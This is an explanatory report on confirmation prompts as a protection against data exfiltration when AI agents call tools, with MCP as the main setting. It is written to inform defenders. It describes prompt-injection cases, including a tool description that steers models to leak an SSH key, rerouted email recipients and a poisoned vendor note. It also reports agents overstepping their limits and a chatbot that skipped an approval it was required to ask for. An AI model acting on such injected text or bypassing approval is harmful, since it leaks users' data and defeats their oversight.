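# Confirmation prompts for AI tool use as a protection against data exfiltration

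## How AI agents use tools and what a confirmation prompt asks

A confirmation prompt is a dialog that holds an AI assistant's action until the user allows or denies it. Many assistants show one before they run a command, change a file or send a message. They need some check of this kind because they can work as AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in several steps by calling tools. Tools are programs that can, for example, search a mailbox, read a document, query a database or publish a page. Giving an agent access to mail and files creates a risk of data exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it. Asking the user first is an obvious response to that risk.

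The user deals with a client, the application on the screen, such as a desktop assistant or a coding tool. The client connects the model to tools, many of which come from other people. Much of that traffic follows an open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released in November 2024. Tool makers package their tools in programs called servers, and any client that follows the standard can use them. (The protocol's own documents call the application a host and keep "client" for the connector inside it. Everyday usage, followed here, is looser.)

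### The path of one request

Suppose a user has a meeting summary open in the client and types "email this summary to Anna".

When the client connects, it asks each server for a list of its tools. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that governs this exchange, each entry gives the tool's name, a description of what it does and a schema, which formally defines the arguments it accepts. Arguments are the values sent with a request, such as the recipient, subject and text for an email tool. The client places the whole list in the model's context, the text the model works from, so the model receives every description in full, while the user may have read none of them. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, examined four clients and found that they either list each tool with its description or show only the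 server's name, its connection status and a switch.

When the user presses enter, the client sends the model one long text containing the system prompt (standing instructions from the client's maker), the tool list and the conversation so far, with the new sentence at the end. The user sees the conversation and the new sentence.

The model replies with a tool call, a request made up of a tool's name and its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything on its own. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. Emailing Anna probably takes two rounds. First, the model calls a contacts tool with the argument "Anna", and the tool returns a record that includes her address. Then the model calls the email tool with that address as the recipient and the summary as the text. The user may see a line on the screen for each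 call, or nothing until the second.

Before the email tool runs, the client can ask the user to approve the call. The prompt typically shows the tool's name and its arguments, sometimes in a collapsed section that the user has to open. The model reads nothing new at this stage because its part of the round is over. The Model Context Protocol advises client makers to show the arguments before the call "to avoid malicious or accidental data exfiltration" and recommends that a person always be able to deny the call. Its overview states that the protocol itself cannot enforce user consent.

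Client makers follow the advice unevenly. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,723 applications on GitHub and found that 37.2% hold a tool call until the user approves it. One application, ChatMCP, opens a dialog that closes only when the user chooses to allow or cancel. Another, NextChat, passes the model's request straight to the tool and writes a line in a log. Anthropic runs web searches and a few other tools on its own servers, and the client usually cannot ask for approval before these run because the work is complete before the response reaches it.

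If the user allows the email, the client passes the call to the server, which runs its code and returns a result, perhaps a note that the email was sent. The model reads the result and either proposes another call, which repeats the cycle, or writes a closing line such as "I've sent the summary to Anna". Many users will read only that line, which is the model's account of events and can't replace a record of them. A server can also answer a call by requesting more information, and the client may then show the user a form. The form collects data for the tool, whereas a confirmation prompt asks for the user's consent.

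### What the model reads and the prompt leaves out

Anna's prompt shows the email's recipient and text, but not the long document from which the model produced them. Before proposing the email, the model had read the descriptions of every connected tool, the contact record and the conversation. In a longer task, it would also have read files, web pages, messages from strangers and the results of earlier calls, including error messages.

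All of this reaches the model as text in one context. Models follow instructions they find in text. They cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a web page, an email or a calendar event (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). Planted text that the model follows is called a prompt injection. If Anna's contact record contained the sentence "copy all messages to the following address", the agent might obey it. The confirmation prompt would then show a second recipient but not the contact record, so the user would have to guess where the recipient came from.

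The same post uses software developer Simon Willison's account of when injection can lead to data theft. The agent must have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An email assistant meets all three conditions by design, since it reads private mail, receives messages from strangers, and can send mail. An agent can also meet them when a user combines tools from different makers, such as a calendar and a code-running tool. Whether a mail-search tool is safe depends on what else the agent can reach, so the maintainers treat the risk as a property of the whole session.

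*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) places the security failure at the moment an unauthorised call runs, rather than when the model reads hostile text. Material that the agent reads during a task may supply facts the task needs, such as Anna's address, but may not by itself add recipients or actions that the user never authorised. A confirmation prompt appears before the call runs and in effect asks the user whether it falls within the task. But the user has to answer with far less information than the model had when it proposed the call. Some harmful calls will be covert actions, meaning that the user cannot tell their real purpose or effect from what the client shows.

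### Three sources of a leak

A hostile tool maker has the most direct route to the model, because the model reads the tool's description before any task begins. Li and Gao built a tool that adds two numbers. Its description told the model to first read the user's private SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, and pass its contents in an extra argument called "sidenote". In seven of ten pairings of client and model, this kind of description got the model to misuse the client's own tools in all five runs. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. The experiment did not test whether a user would have noticed the misuse at a confirmation prompt. A second description, relevant to the email to Anna, told the model that the actual recipient of any email was the attacker's address. The model then changed the recipient in its call to a legitimate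 email tool. The hostile tool never ran, so there was no call to it for the user to approve.

A tool can also become malicious after the user installs it. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes a demonstration in which a server advertised a harmless instruction at installation, then switched to a malicious one after its second use to target WhatsApp messages. Servers can also mislabel tools. Clients may skip the prompt for a tool that a server marks as "read-only", but the Model Context Protocol maintainers point out that a server can make this claim and delete files anyway.

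In the second case, the tools are legitimate and the hostile text is in something the agent reads. The attacker needs no access to the user's computer and only has to get a document, message or web page in front of the agent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. Partway through the job, instructions injected into a vendor's note steer the agent. It then uses a permitted tool to send a file with an unremarkable name to an approved recipient. Nothing in those details would alarm a careful reader. To notice the problem, the user would have to know what was in the file and remember the limit they had set at the start.

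The third source is overreach, an action beyond the task the user gave, which can happen without an attacker. Besides prompt injection, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives three reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and take a step towards the user's goal that the user would not have approved. It may misjudge how far the effects of an action reach. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic evaluates for but had not seen in practice when it published the list. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In another, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automated check blocked it. Overreach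 can also harm people other than the user. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, drew attention to an ABC News report about an assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes too far ahead and removed another customer from a waiting list.

An overreaching agent is not trying to hide anything from the user, so its calls are probably easier to recognize for what they are than those of an attacker, who has every reason to make a harmful call look routine. Willison also distinguishes accidental damage from prompt injection, and he worries more about prompt injection.

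### What each answer commits the user to

The prompt usually offers some version of three answers. "Allow once" is the narrowest form of consent, because it approves only a single call with the arguments on the screen. If that call sends an email, the user cannot take it back. The call's result also enters the context, where it can influence what the model proposes next.

A standing permission also covers later calls. The user may give it through an "always allow" button or a rule in a settings file. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) notes that the Claude chatbot gives each permission one of three settings: "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Someone who picks "Always allow" for the email tool while writing to Anna also consents to later messages whose recipients and text they have not seen, and which an attacker may have written. A rule can also allow more than it appears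 to. Anthropic observes that letting the agent in a coding tool run any Python program is practically the same as letting it run any command.

Standing permission can also become outdated, because the tool behind it can change. The NSA warns that a server the user already trusts can often gain new capabilities or reach new data without a new request for approval. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes the same problem. If a system checks permissions only at start-up rather than at every call, an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow".

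Denying a call stops it, but what the agent does next depends on the client. ChatMCP discards the pending calls when the user cancels. When the automated check in Anthropic's coding tool blocks an action, the model receives the refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. Either way, the hostile text stays in the context, so an agent under its influence could propose the same leak in another form. If the user was wrong to deny the call, they lose a legitimate action, and Anna, for example, does not get her summary.

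### What would count as meaningful protection

A confirmation prompt prevents a leak only if it appears before the harmful action (coverage), the user could recognise the harm from it (visibility), and the user then refuses (refusal rate). Any of these can fail on its own, so a system that prompts before every email can still leak data. Together, the three determine the chance of catching a leak.

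Confirmation prompts should be judged by both the leaks users stop and the harmless work they block. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions in a week and five would leak something, a user who denies everything stops all five leaks but loses 995 pieces of useful work, while a user who allows everything loses no work but stops no leaks. A measure that counts only leaks or only lost work would rate one of these users as perfect. For its own automated check, Anthropic reports both the share of dangerous actions it lets through and the share of harmless actions it blocks. The same two rates can describe a person answering prompts, though prompts also take that person's time and attention. People who answer many prompts that are nearly all harmless tend to stop looking closely, which is known as approval fatigue, and so they let more dangerous actions through.

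Instead of confirming tool calls, the user could run the agent with no checks. They could also use an automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks each call, which Anthropic made the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. Or they could put the agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network addresses it can reach. The Model Context Protocol maintainers recommend sandboxes or network controls to anyone who needs a guarantee against exfiltration. But an agent whose job is to email Anna needs some access outside the sandbox, and data can leak through that same access.

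Whether a safeguard is an improvement depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic judged its automated reviewer, even with its mistakes, a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but arguably a step back for people who carefully approve every action by hand. Likewise, a fair comparison between human approval and its alternatives should reflect how users actually respond to prompts, when they are tired and in the middle of something else, rather than how the attentive reader the designers wrote for would respond.

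## What current products show the user and when they ask

Researchers have used the products and read their source code and documentation to find out which ones show a confirmation prompt, before which actions, and what the prompt displays. These findings go out of date quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic changed when its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for confirmation, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps, so a description that was accurate in June can already be misleading.

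### What the standard asks of client makers

The tools page in the current revision of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, states that "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call. It adds that client makers SHOULD make clear which tools the model can use, signal visibly when a tool runs, and present confirmation prompts "for operations". A list of security points further down the page recommends prompts only for "sensitive operations", and each client maker decides what counts as sensitive.

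In technical standards, the capitalised word MUST marks a requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason. None of the sentences on user approval uses MUST, so a client that never asks the user anything can still conform to the standard. The same page does set requirements on other points. Clients must treat a tool's labels about its own behaviour as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and over one type of connection they must reject any tool whose header settings break the formatting rules.

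The Model Context Protocol standard recommends an approval step before a tool runs, but clients don't have to include one, and the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi write that the standard does not specify any approval mechanism that should come before a tool runs. Taken literally, that is wrong, because the November 2025 revision, which was in force when they finished searching for applications on 11 June 2026, still says that a human SHOULD be in the loop. Their claim holds only in the weaker sense that the approval step is optional.

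The July 2026 revision, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as final, kept this advice but removed protocol-level sessions, so each request is now independent (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a client offers to allow a tool "for this session", the client alone decides when that session starts and ends.

### How many products can ask

Majeed and colleagues searched GitHub for applications that connect to MCP servers and excluded projects with fewer than ten stars. They then used a language model, gpt-5-mini, to read up to 20 files related to user control from each of the remaining 1,723. They counted an application as having an approval step only if its code clearly showed a step that blocks the call until the user answers. When they checked 30 applications by hand, the model's labels were correct 96.5% of the time across all the study's categories.

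By this method, 37.2% of applications have an approval step, 77.2% let the user switch servers or tools on and off, and 90.8% keep logs. The most common combination, at 40.0%, is a log and an on/off switch with no approval step. Another 32.3% have all three controls. One in five has neither a switch nor an approval step, so any connected tool runs whenever the model requests it, and 3.5% have none of the three controls.

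A switch is a much weaker control than a prompt because the user sets it before the task begins, and the tool then runs without asking, as it does under a standing permission. A log can help the user reconstruct a leak but cannot stop one. The researchers also counted ordinary application logs, which many users will never open.

The 37.2% is a poor measure of how many people are protected, because a project with ten stars counts as much as one with thousands of users. Nearly a third of the sample consists of developer tools and infrastructure, where an approval dialog may make less sense than in an assistant. The count also doesn't show whether the approval step is on by default. The true share could be somewhat higher, since a model that reads 20 files can miss a dialog defined in another file. The sample excludes closed products such as ChatGPT.

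Confirmation prompts are more common among well-known products. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, catalogued 21 production systems as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and Manus. Fifteen had confirmation prompts, which the paper calls runtime approval. Sixteen let the user set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 accepted written rules.

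These counts come from official documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and incident reports. One researcher coded most of the material, and a second did spot checks. The 15 are therefore systems whose makers describe an approval step, whether or not it is on by default. The gap between 15 of 21 and 37.2% probably has two causes. Wang and colleagues chose widely used products, while the GitHub sample includes many small projects. Wang and colleagues also counted approval of any kind of action, while Majeed and colleagues looked only at calls to MCP tools.

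### Five agents in use, May and June 2026

For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Alexandra Michael and Franziska Roesner of the University of Washington used five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026 to see how the products behave in practice, which documentation may not show. The agents were the Claude chatbot; Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that works on the user's files; ChatGPT in its ordinary chat mode; ChatGPT in agent mode, where the model controls a remote browser; and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

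The researchers set up each agent in a clean environment with a new account. They gave the chatbots access to a test Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a local folder. Then they asked each agent to do tasks it should have been able to do, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated the request under every available setting. Finally, they withdrew the permission and checked whether that had worked.

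The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the "Needs approval" setting was selected for that action. The browser's console, a technical log that few users see, showed that the tool call had a field marking approval as not required. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

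Michael and Roesner conclude that a model sometimes decides, without telling the user, whether a call under "Needs approval" really needs approval. They could not look inside the product to confirm this, and a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the prompt was certainly missing. No data leaked in this case, because a draft stays in the mailbox until somebody sends it. The larger problem is that a user who picks "Needs approval" cannot tell which actions the product will exempt, and the only stricter choice is to block the tool.

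Once a user had let Claude Cowork read or delete files in a folder, nothing in the app could revoke that access. A new session started without the permission, but the old session stayed in the history and still had it when reopened, although the prompt's warning suggested otherwise. As far as the researchers could tell, users could permanently remove the permission only through operating system features, where available, or by uninstalling the app.

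ChatGPT in chat mode was the strictest of the five. It asked for explicit approval of every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance or turn off the prompts. It also refused to send one email they requested because the text imitated a prompt injection, and it cited OpenAI's safety checks when it refused.

Agent mode had no permission settings, and users could not approve or deny what the agent did in the remote browser. The agent freely did things there that needed approval in chat mode, such as opening Gmail. For data exfiltration, this gap is worse than a badly worded dialog, because even careful users can't deny an action they are never asked about.

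Codex asked users for confirmation by default. It also offered an automated reviewer, which users could turn on and then turn off again at any time. The choice covered every tool in the session, so users could not let the reviewer approve routine file edits while approving outgoing messages themselves.

The walkthrough covered a few permissions in two companies' products at one point in time. These products change often and do not always behave consistently. The walkthrough is good evidence that the gaps existed, but it gives little indication of how often users ran into them. Anthropic has since changed its defaults.

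### What the dialog displays

All four desktop clients that Li and Gao examined (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) asked by default before each tool call. But if a client collapses the details of a call, the user can allow an email without having seen the recipient.

Huang, Huang and Milani Fard compared seven clients in November 2025 for *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026). To rate how visible arguments were, they registered tools with few and many arguments, short and long, triggered them and took screenshots of the approval dialogs. They rated visibility "high" if the dialog showed every argument and value prominently, "partial" if the user had to scroll and might miss key information, and "low" if the dialog hid or cut off arguments or required extensive scrolling. A client got a "yes" for warnings only if it described the risk of an operation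 instead of showing a generic request for approval.

| Client | Arguments visible | Risk warnings | Sandbox | Logs the user can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Partial | Yes | Unknown | Partial |
| Claude Code | Partial | Partial | Possible | Unknown |
| Cursor | Low | No | Possible | No |
| Cline | High | Yes | No | Yes |
| Continue | Partial | Partial | No | Partial |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Partial | Possible | Unknown |
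| Langflow | Low | Partial | No | No |

Only Cline showed all the arguments clearly. In the other six clients, the user had to scroll or could not see everything. That matters because stolen data can be sent in any argument, including one at the bottom of a long list. However, Cline was one of three clients with no documented sandbox to contain a call that the user allowed by mistake.

The sandbox column has the weakest evidence. Huang and colleagues ran out of time to test sandboxing, so they relied on documentation and public descriptions, and "possible" covers features they did not verify or that came only with paid enterprise versions. The other ratings are their own judgements of particular versions, which are now about a year old. They tested Claude Code 2.0.25. In November 2026, Claude Code's documentation mentions versions as late as 2.1.311 and describes a sandbox for shell commands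 that the operating system enforces.

The other two of the six security features compared were validation of tool descriptions and detection of injected instructions. None of the six covers whether the prompt shows the user where an argument came from. A client could score well on all six and still display an attacker's address found in Anna's email the same way it displays Anna's own address.

### What "always allow" attaches to

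The words "always allow" don't make clear what the approval covers or how long it lasts. The first four rows below come from the May and June 2026 walkthrough, and the last comes from Anthropic's Claude Code documentation as of late November 2026.

| Product | What one approval or setting can cover | How the user takes it back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | One kind of action in a connected service, such as creating drafts | Change the setting |
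| Claude Cowork | Reading or deleting files in a folder, for as long as the session exists | No way found inside the app |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | A single action | Nothing to take back |
| Codex, automated review | Every tool in the current session, with a model deciding on each action | Turn the review off |
| Claude Code | A tool, a command pattern or a folder, for a session or permanently | End the session, or remove the rule or saved answer |

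5ire, one of the open-source applications in the GitHub study, asks the user whether a tool may run always, never or only once. The basic form of the auto-run feature that Li and Gao describe lets every tool on every connected server run without asking, including tools on servers the user has forgotten about. The detailed form does this only for the tools and servers the user picks.

Claude Code offers permissions of many different scopes, which makes it hard for users to know what they have agreed to. A rule can cover all shell commands, every command that begins with a given word, or one exact command, such as the one that runs a project's tests. The acceptEdits mode lets the agent edit files in the working folder and run common file commands, such as moving and deleting, without asking. Some prompts offer permission only for the current session, for example to edit the project's configuration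 folder. Others save the answer permanently, so if the user agrees to "keep allowing" reads outside the working folder, Claude Code does not ask that question again.

A rule for a command matches the words of the command. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule "approves the command, not its hosts", the computers the command connects to. The test command runs whatever script the project defines, so an approval still applies after somebody, or the agent, rewrites the script. To control where data goes, the user also needs a limit on the destination. Anthropic's auto mode, which uses an automated reviewer, has such limits for sandboxed commands. A command must list the hosts it needs, and the reviewer checks the list even when one of the user's rules already allows the command.

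Wang and colleagues observe that "always allow" clicks and session-wide approvals widen an agent's reach and that products offer little to narrow it again. They found a way to shrink permissions in only two systems, the administrator policy in Cursor and an agent called OpenClaw. Michael and Roesner, however, credit commercial agents with letting users change their permissions over time, which few of the academic proposals they reviewed allow. The two findings are compatible if one distinguishes a settings menu from active help. A Claude chatbot user can find the right menu and change "Always allow" back to "Needs approval". Wang and colleagues looked for more active help, including notices that permissions have grown and ways to tighten a boundary in the middle of a session, and almost no product offers those.

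In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks the matching action in every mode, including the one that skips nearly all other checks. The user has to anticipate the harmful action and write the rule before an attacker tries it.

### The change of defaults in 2026

Until the summer, new Claude Code sessions started in what Anthropic now calls Manual mode. In this mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, but it can read files in the working folder and run read-only commands without asking. An agent can therefore read both hostile text and private data before any confirmation prompt appears, and the user can stop a leak only when the agent tries to send the data out.

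On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through a cloud provider had to opt in at first. By late November, the documentation listed auto mode as the default mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan and provider, from version 2.1.283 onwards.

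Claude Code still starts in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. It also does so in unattended runs when no mode has been set, and in those runs it denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it. People who had chosen a different default keep it, although Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch.

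On 22 October, Anthropic updated its August announcement to extend the change beyond coding. Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations. The update does not list the apps, so it is unclear whether the chatbot setting that Michael and Roesner tested in June still works as they described.

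Claude Code now prompts the user only as an exception. When the reviewer blocks an action, the user gets a notification and can look up the action and approve it for another attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting. It still asks the user directly about some actions, including those covered by a rule the user wrote to force a prompt, the use of tools whose makers marked them as needing a person's consent, and the first attempt to read a file outside the working folder.

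One of the remaining prompts appears when the agent tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. The terminal shows a two-minute countdown, and if the user doesn't answer in time, Claude Code denies the command and the agent carries on with other work. After three unanswered prompts of this kind, it denies further attempts without asking. This is a sensible design for a destructive command because an absent user loses nothing. The countdown covers only deletions of this kind. The reviewer usually decides whether an outgoing message can be sent, and if it approves, the message goes without a prompt. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending secrets outside, and a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

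Since version 2.1.247, the prompt for a shell command in manual mode has offered the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Plan mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before changing anything, has a similar option that approves the plan and starts auto mode. A user who only wants to get past one prompt can thus turn off most of the later ones. This removes a check for users who were reading each prompt, though it may be an improvement for those who were approving everything anyway.

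OpenAI's current defaults are less clear. In June 2026, ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action, agent mode asked about none, and Codex asked by default, with automated review as an option. In July, an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested Codex for Anthropic in two modes, Auto-review and Full Access, and OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. The test confirms that both modes exist but doesn't show which one a new user gets. Cursor, Windsurf and Cline asked before each call by default when Li and Gao examined them in 2025, but that finding is too old to be a reliable guide to what they do now.

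Wang and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no deployed system trusted a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Anthropic's new default is nearly an exception, since most actions that the reviewer approves never reach the user. Anthropic still brings in a person after repeated blocks and for particular kinds of action, and it recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems.

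A product's default setting also affects only the users who keep it. Anthropic's usage data indicate that many Claude Code users had already loosened their prompts before August. Others have probably gone back to Manual mode since. When two people see the same dialog with the recipient clearly shown, one may check the address against the one they know, while the other may press "allow" to get on with their work. Learning how people respond requires observing them, because screenshots, source code and settings menus are the same in both cases.

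## Which leaks an approval step could catch in principle

Some leaks would get past a confirmation prompt even if every user read every dialog carefully. Others would be visible in the dialog, and the outcome would depend on the person reading it. Sorting leaks into these groups doesn't require data on user behaviour, because it depends only on when the client shows a prompt and what the prompt displays.

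### The arithmetic of a prompt

Coverage, visibility and refusal rate multiply, because each is a share of the harmful actions that met the condition before it:

chance of stopping a leak = coverage × visibility × refusal rate

In an invented example, a client prompts for half of the actions that would leak data, half of those prompts show enough to reveal the harm, and users deny 30% of the requests they could recognise as harmful. The prompts stop 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 7.5% of leaks. Out of 1,000 leaks, 925 succeed: 500 because no prompt appeared, 250 because the prompt didn't reveal the harm, and 175 because the user approved a request that was visibly harmful. Training users to deny every visibly harmful request would prevent only the last group, raising the share of leaks stopped to 25%.

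The formula leaves out denials that happen to stop an unnoticed leak, such as when people misread a call or no longer want the work done. If an experiment includes requests whose harm is hidden, the share of all harmful requests that people denied already reflects poor visibility, so adjusting that share for visibility again would count it twice.

An agent under hostile influence can also ask again after a denial. If a user refuses each attempt 60% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of refusing three in a row is 0.6³, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 78%. That chance would be lower if a user who had just denied an odd email looked harder at the next one, and higher if the user gave in to make the dialog go away.

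*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulates a more persistent attacker, a fully compromised model that keeps trying to get requests past a reviewer who catches 90% of violations, with no other safeguard behind the reviewer. Even without reviewer fatigue, the attacker got a severe action through in 92.6% of episodes, about what 25 independent requests would give (1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%). No people took part and the 90% is an assumption, but the result hardly depends on it, since any fixed chance of error adds up over enough attempts.

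Under the proposed remedy, the system automatically denies all requests after a set number in one episode. How much this cap helps depends on the reviewer's accuracy. If the cap allows three requests and all three are bad, a reviewer who catches 90% of bad requests lets at least one through 27% of the time, and a reviewer who catches 60% does so 78% of the time.

Cautious users also block legitimate work, and they block more of it as the number of harmless prompts grows. Suppose a user answers 1,000 prompts, one of them harmful, and wrongly denies 5% of the harmless ones, or about 50. If the same user has a 60% chance of refusing the harmful request, roughly one denial in 84 stops a leak. The other 83 only delay the user, who gets very little encouragement to stay suspicious.

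### The case for asking when data leaves

The strongest argument for prompts is that a user can catch a leak without knowing what the model has read. However an attacker misled the model, stolen data needs a destination, which is usually one of the arguments of the call. If the prompt shows the tool, the data and the recipient, the user can notice that the recipient is wrong. Someone emailing a meeting summary to Anna can see that a stranger's address does not belong there, even without understanding prompt injection. Li and Gao's hostile description, which got the model to change the recipient of an email, would fail against a user who checked the address. This is presumably why the Model Context Protocol gives data exfiltration as its reason for showing the arguments.

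*Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026), by Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu, makes a similar argument in security engineering terms. An attacker needs a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. Guarding the source is difficult, and Shadwell and Spânu compare spotting a well-made injection to detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it. Their example is a 2025 email that read like a routine follow-up about staff restructuring. In tests, it worked half the time against ChatGPT when the user had asked for research on the day's emails. A confirmation prompt at the sink avoids this difficulty because the user judges where the data is going and can ignore how persuasive the email was.

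ChatGPT has a safeguard of this kind, called Safe Url, which checks whether information the assistant learned in the conversation is about to reach a third party. If so, it either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI describes such cases as rare because the model usually refuses the injected instruction on its own. With fewer prompts, users wrongly deny fewer harmless actions. If they wrongly deny 5% of harmless requests, they block about one harmless action when 20 prompts include one harmful request, compared with about 50 when there are 1,000 harmless requests.

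OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check for web addresses. Loading a page sends its full address to the site, so an attacker who owns the site can read any data the model was tricked into adding to the address. ChatGPT therefore compares the exact address with an index of public pages, built by a crawler that had no access to anyone's conversations. If the address was already public, it is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, and the agent loads it without asking. Otherwise the agent looks for another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation. OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted sites, partly because a trusted site can redirect the request to an untrusted one. Strict lists also cause frequent false alarms, which can "train people to click through prompts without thinking".

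The argument holds only if the prompt appears and shows the data and the destination in full. The user must also know which destination is right, which is easy when the recipient is Anna and much harder when it is a supplier's new accounts department. And the harm must lie in sending the data shown to the recipient shown.

### When the prompt is missing or cut short

Often no prompt appears. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 41 popular open-source programs that connect models to tools and found that 32 had no approval step by default. Part of the reason is that either the client or the server could ask the user, and each can leave it to the other. Some server developers explained that they expect the client to ask. A server can ask only through a client that agrees to display the question. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that by default ask this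 way before a destructive action, such as deleting data or sending a message. When the client cannot display the question, 130 of them can still run without an answer from a person. Some go straight ahead, and others accept a confirmation that the model can supply itself.

A client that asks before every message can still miss a leak if its designers defined sending too narrowly. Loading an image or previewing a link looks like reading to the designer, but the request can also send out data in the web address, and the user may see nothing. The email draft that the Claude chatbot created without asking is a smaller gap of the same type.

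A confirmation prompt can hide the information the user needs. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, pointed to a client whose dialog left part of a long argument off-screen, and six of the seven clients that Huang and colleagues compared later that year did not show every argument plainly. A user who can't see the relevant arguments is approving a transfer without having seen the data or perhaps even the recipient, which undermines the case for asking when data leaves. A full display can also fail if the user can't interpret it. A file name doesn't show what the file contains, and few people could pick out private data in a long web address.

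When a user grants a standing permission, calls that match the rule no longer trigger a prompt, so the approval step can't catch leaks through them, however careful the user is. Such permissions are appealing because they spare users many prompts. Wang and colleagues give the example that, in the spring of 2026, asking Claude Code to restructure one module of a program could set off dozens.

### Tools that change after approval

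Security researchers showed in 2025 that a tool's description can steer a model without the user seeing it. In June 2026, Microsoft warned that a description can also change after an organisation has approved the tool, and that some configurations do not then ask for new approval. It added that each action the agent takes after such a change can look legitimate. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a server notify clients when its list of tools changes, but the protocol's tools page does not require the client to ask the user for approval again.

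A tool's inputs can change too. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes a tool for running commands on the Desktop Commander server. In one release, the tool accepted a command and a time limit. In the next, it also accepted a choice of shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old request still worked, so the update would normally count as compatible, but a user's rule written with one shell in mind no longer determined what could run. For data exfiltration, new destinations are more worrying. For example, Firecrawl, a web-scraping service, added an argument for a webhook, an address to which a service sends data.

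Ameur and colleagues checked whether eight products ask for approval again when a tool starts to accept more than the user originally approved. Six do not, including three kits for developers, and the researchers could not determine what the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor, do. VS Code, a widely used code editor, identifies a tool by its name, so an earlier approval carries over to the changed version. Web browsers treat a similar problem more strictly and disable an extension if an update adds a permission.

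A client could fix this by asking again after every change, but it would have to ask often. The study compared 604 releases of 39 public servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. A client that asked whenever any part of an existing tool's definition changed would have asked 2,004 times, and 807 of those requests would have been only about a reworded title or description. The study's own rule, which asks only when the new version might accept something the old one did not, reduces the total to 645. But it ignores descriptions, so it would miss the kind of change Microsoft warned about. To catch those changes, a client would have to show users hundreds of rewordings, nearly all of them harmless.

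The sample consists of official and heavily downloaded servers, so the totals measure the burden of each rule for those servers and can't be used to estimate how often tools change in general. A rule based on a tool's definition cannot catch a server that keeps the definition the same but changes what the tool does with the data, because nothing changes on the client's side, or the user's.

### Harm that lies in earlier steps

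*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, by S M Asif Hossain and colleagues, covers leaks in which every detail of the final call is acceptable. In the supplier invoice case, the injected text led the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, although the user had said that the auditor should get only summary totals. The request to send report.csv to the auditor looks ordinary, but it is forbidden because of what the agent did several steps earlier.

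Hossain and colleagues call a violation local if it is evident from the proposed call and its arguments, as when the agent tries to send something to a prohibited recipient. A violation is cumulative if a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the call to earlier events. Showing the destination prominently is enough for local violations, but it doesn't help with the invoices, because their destination is correct.

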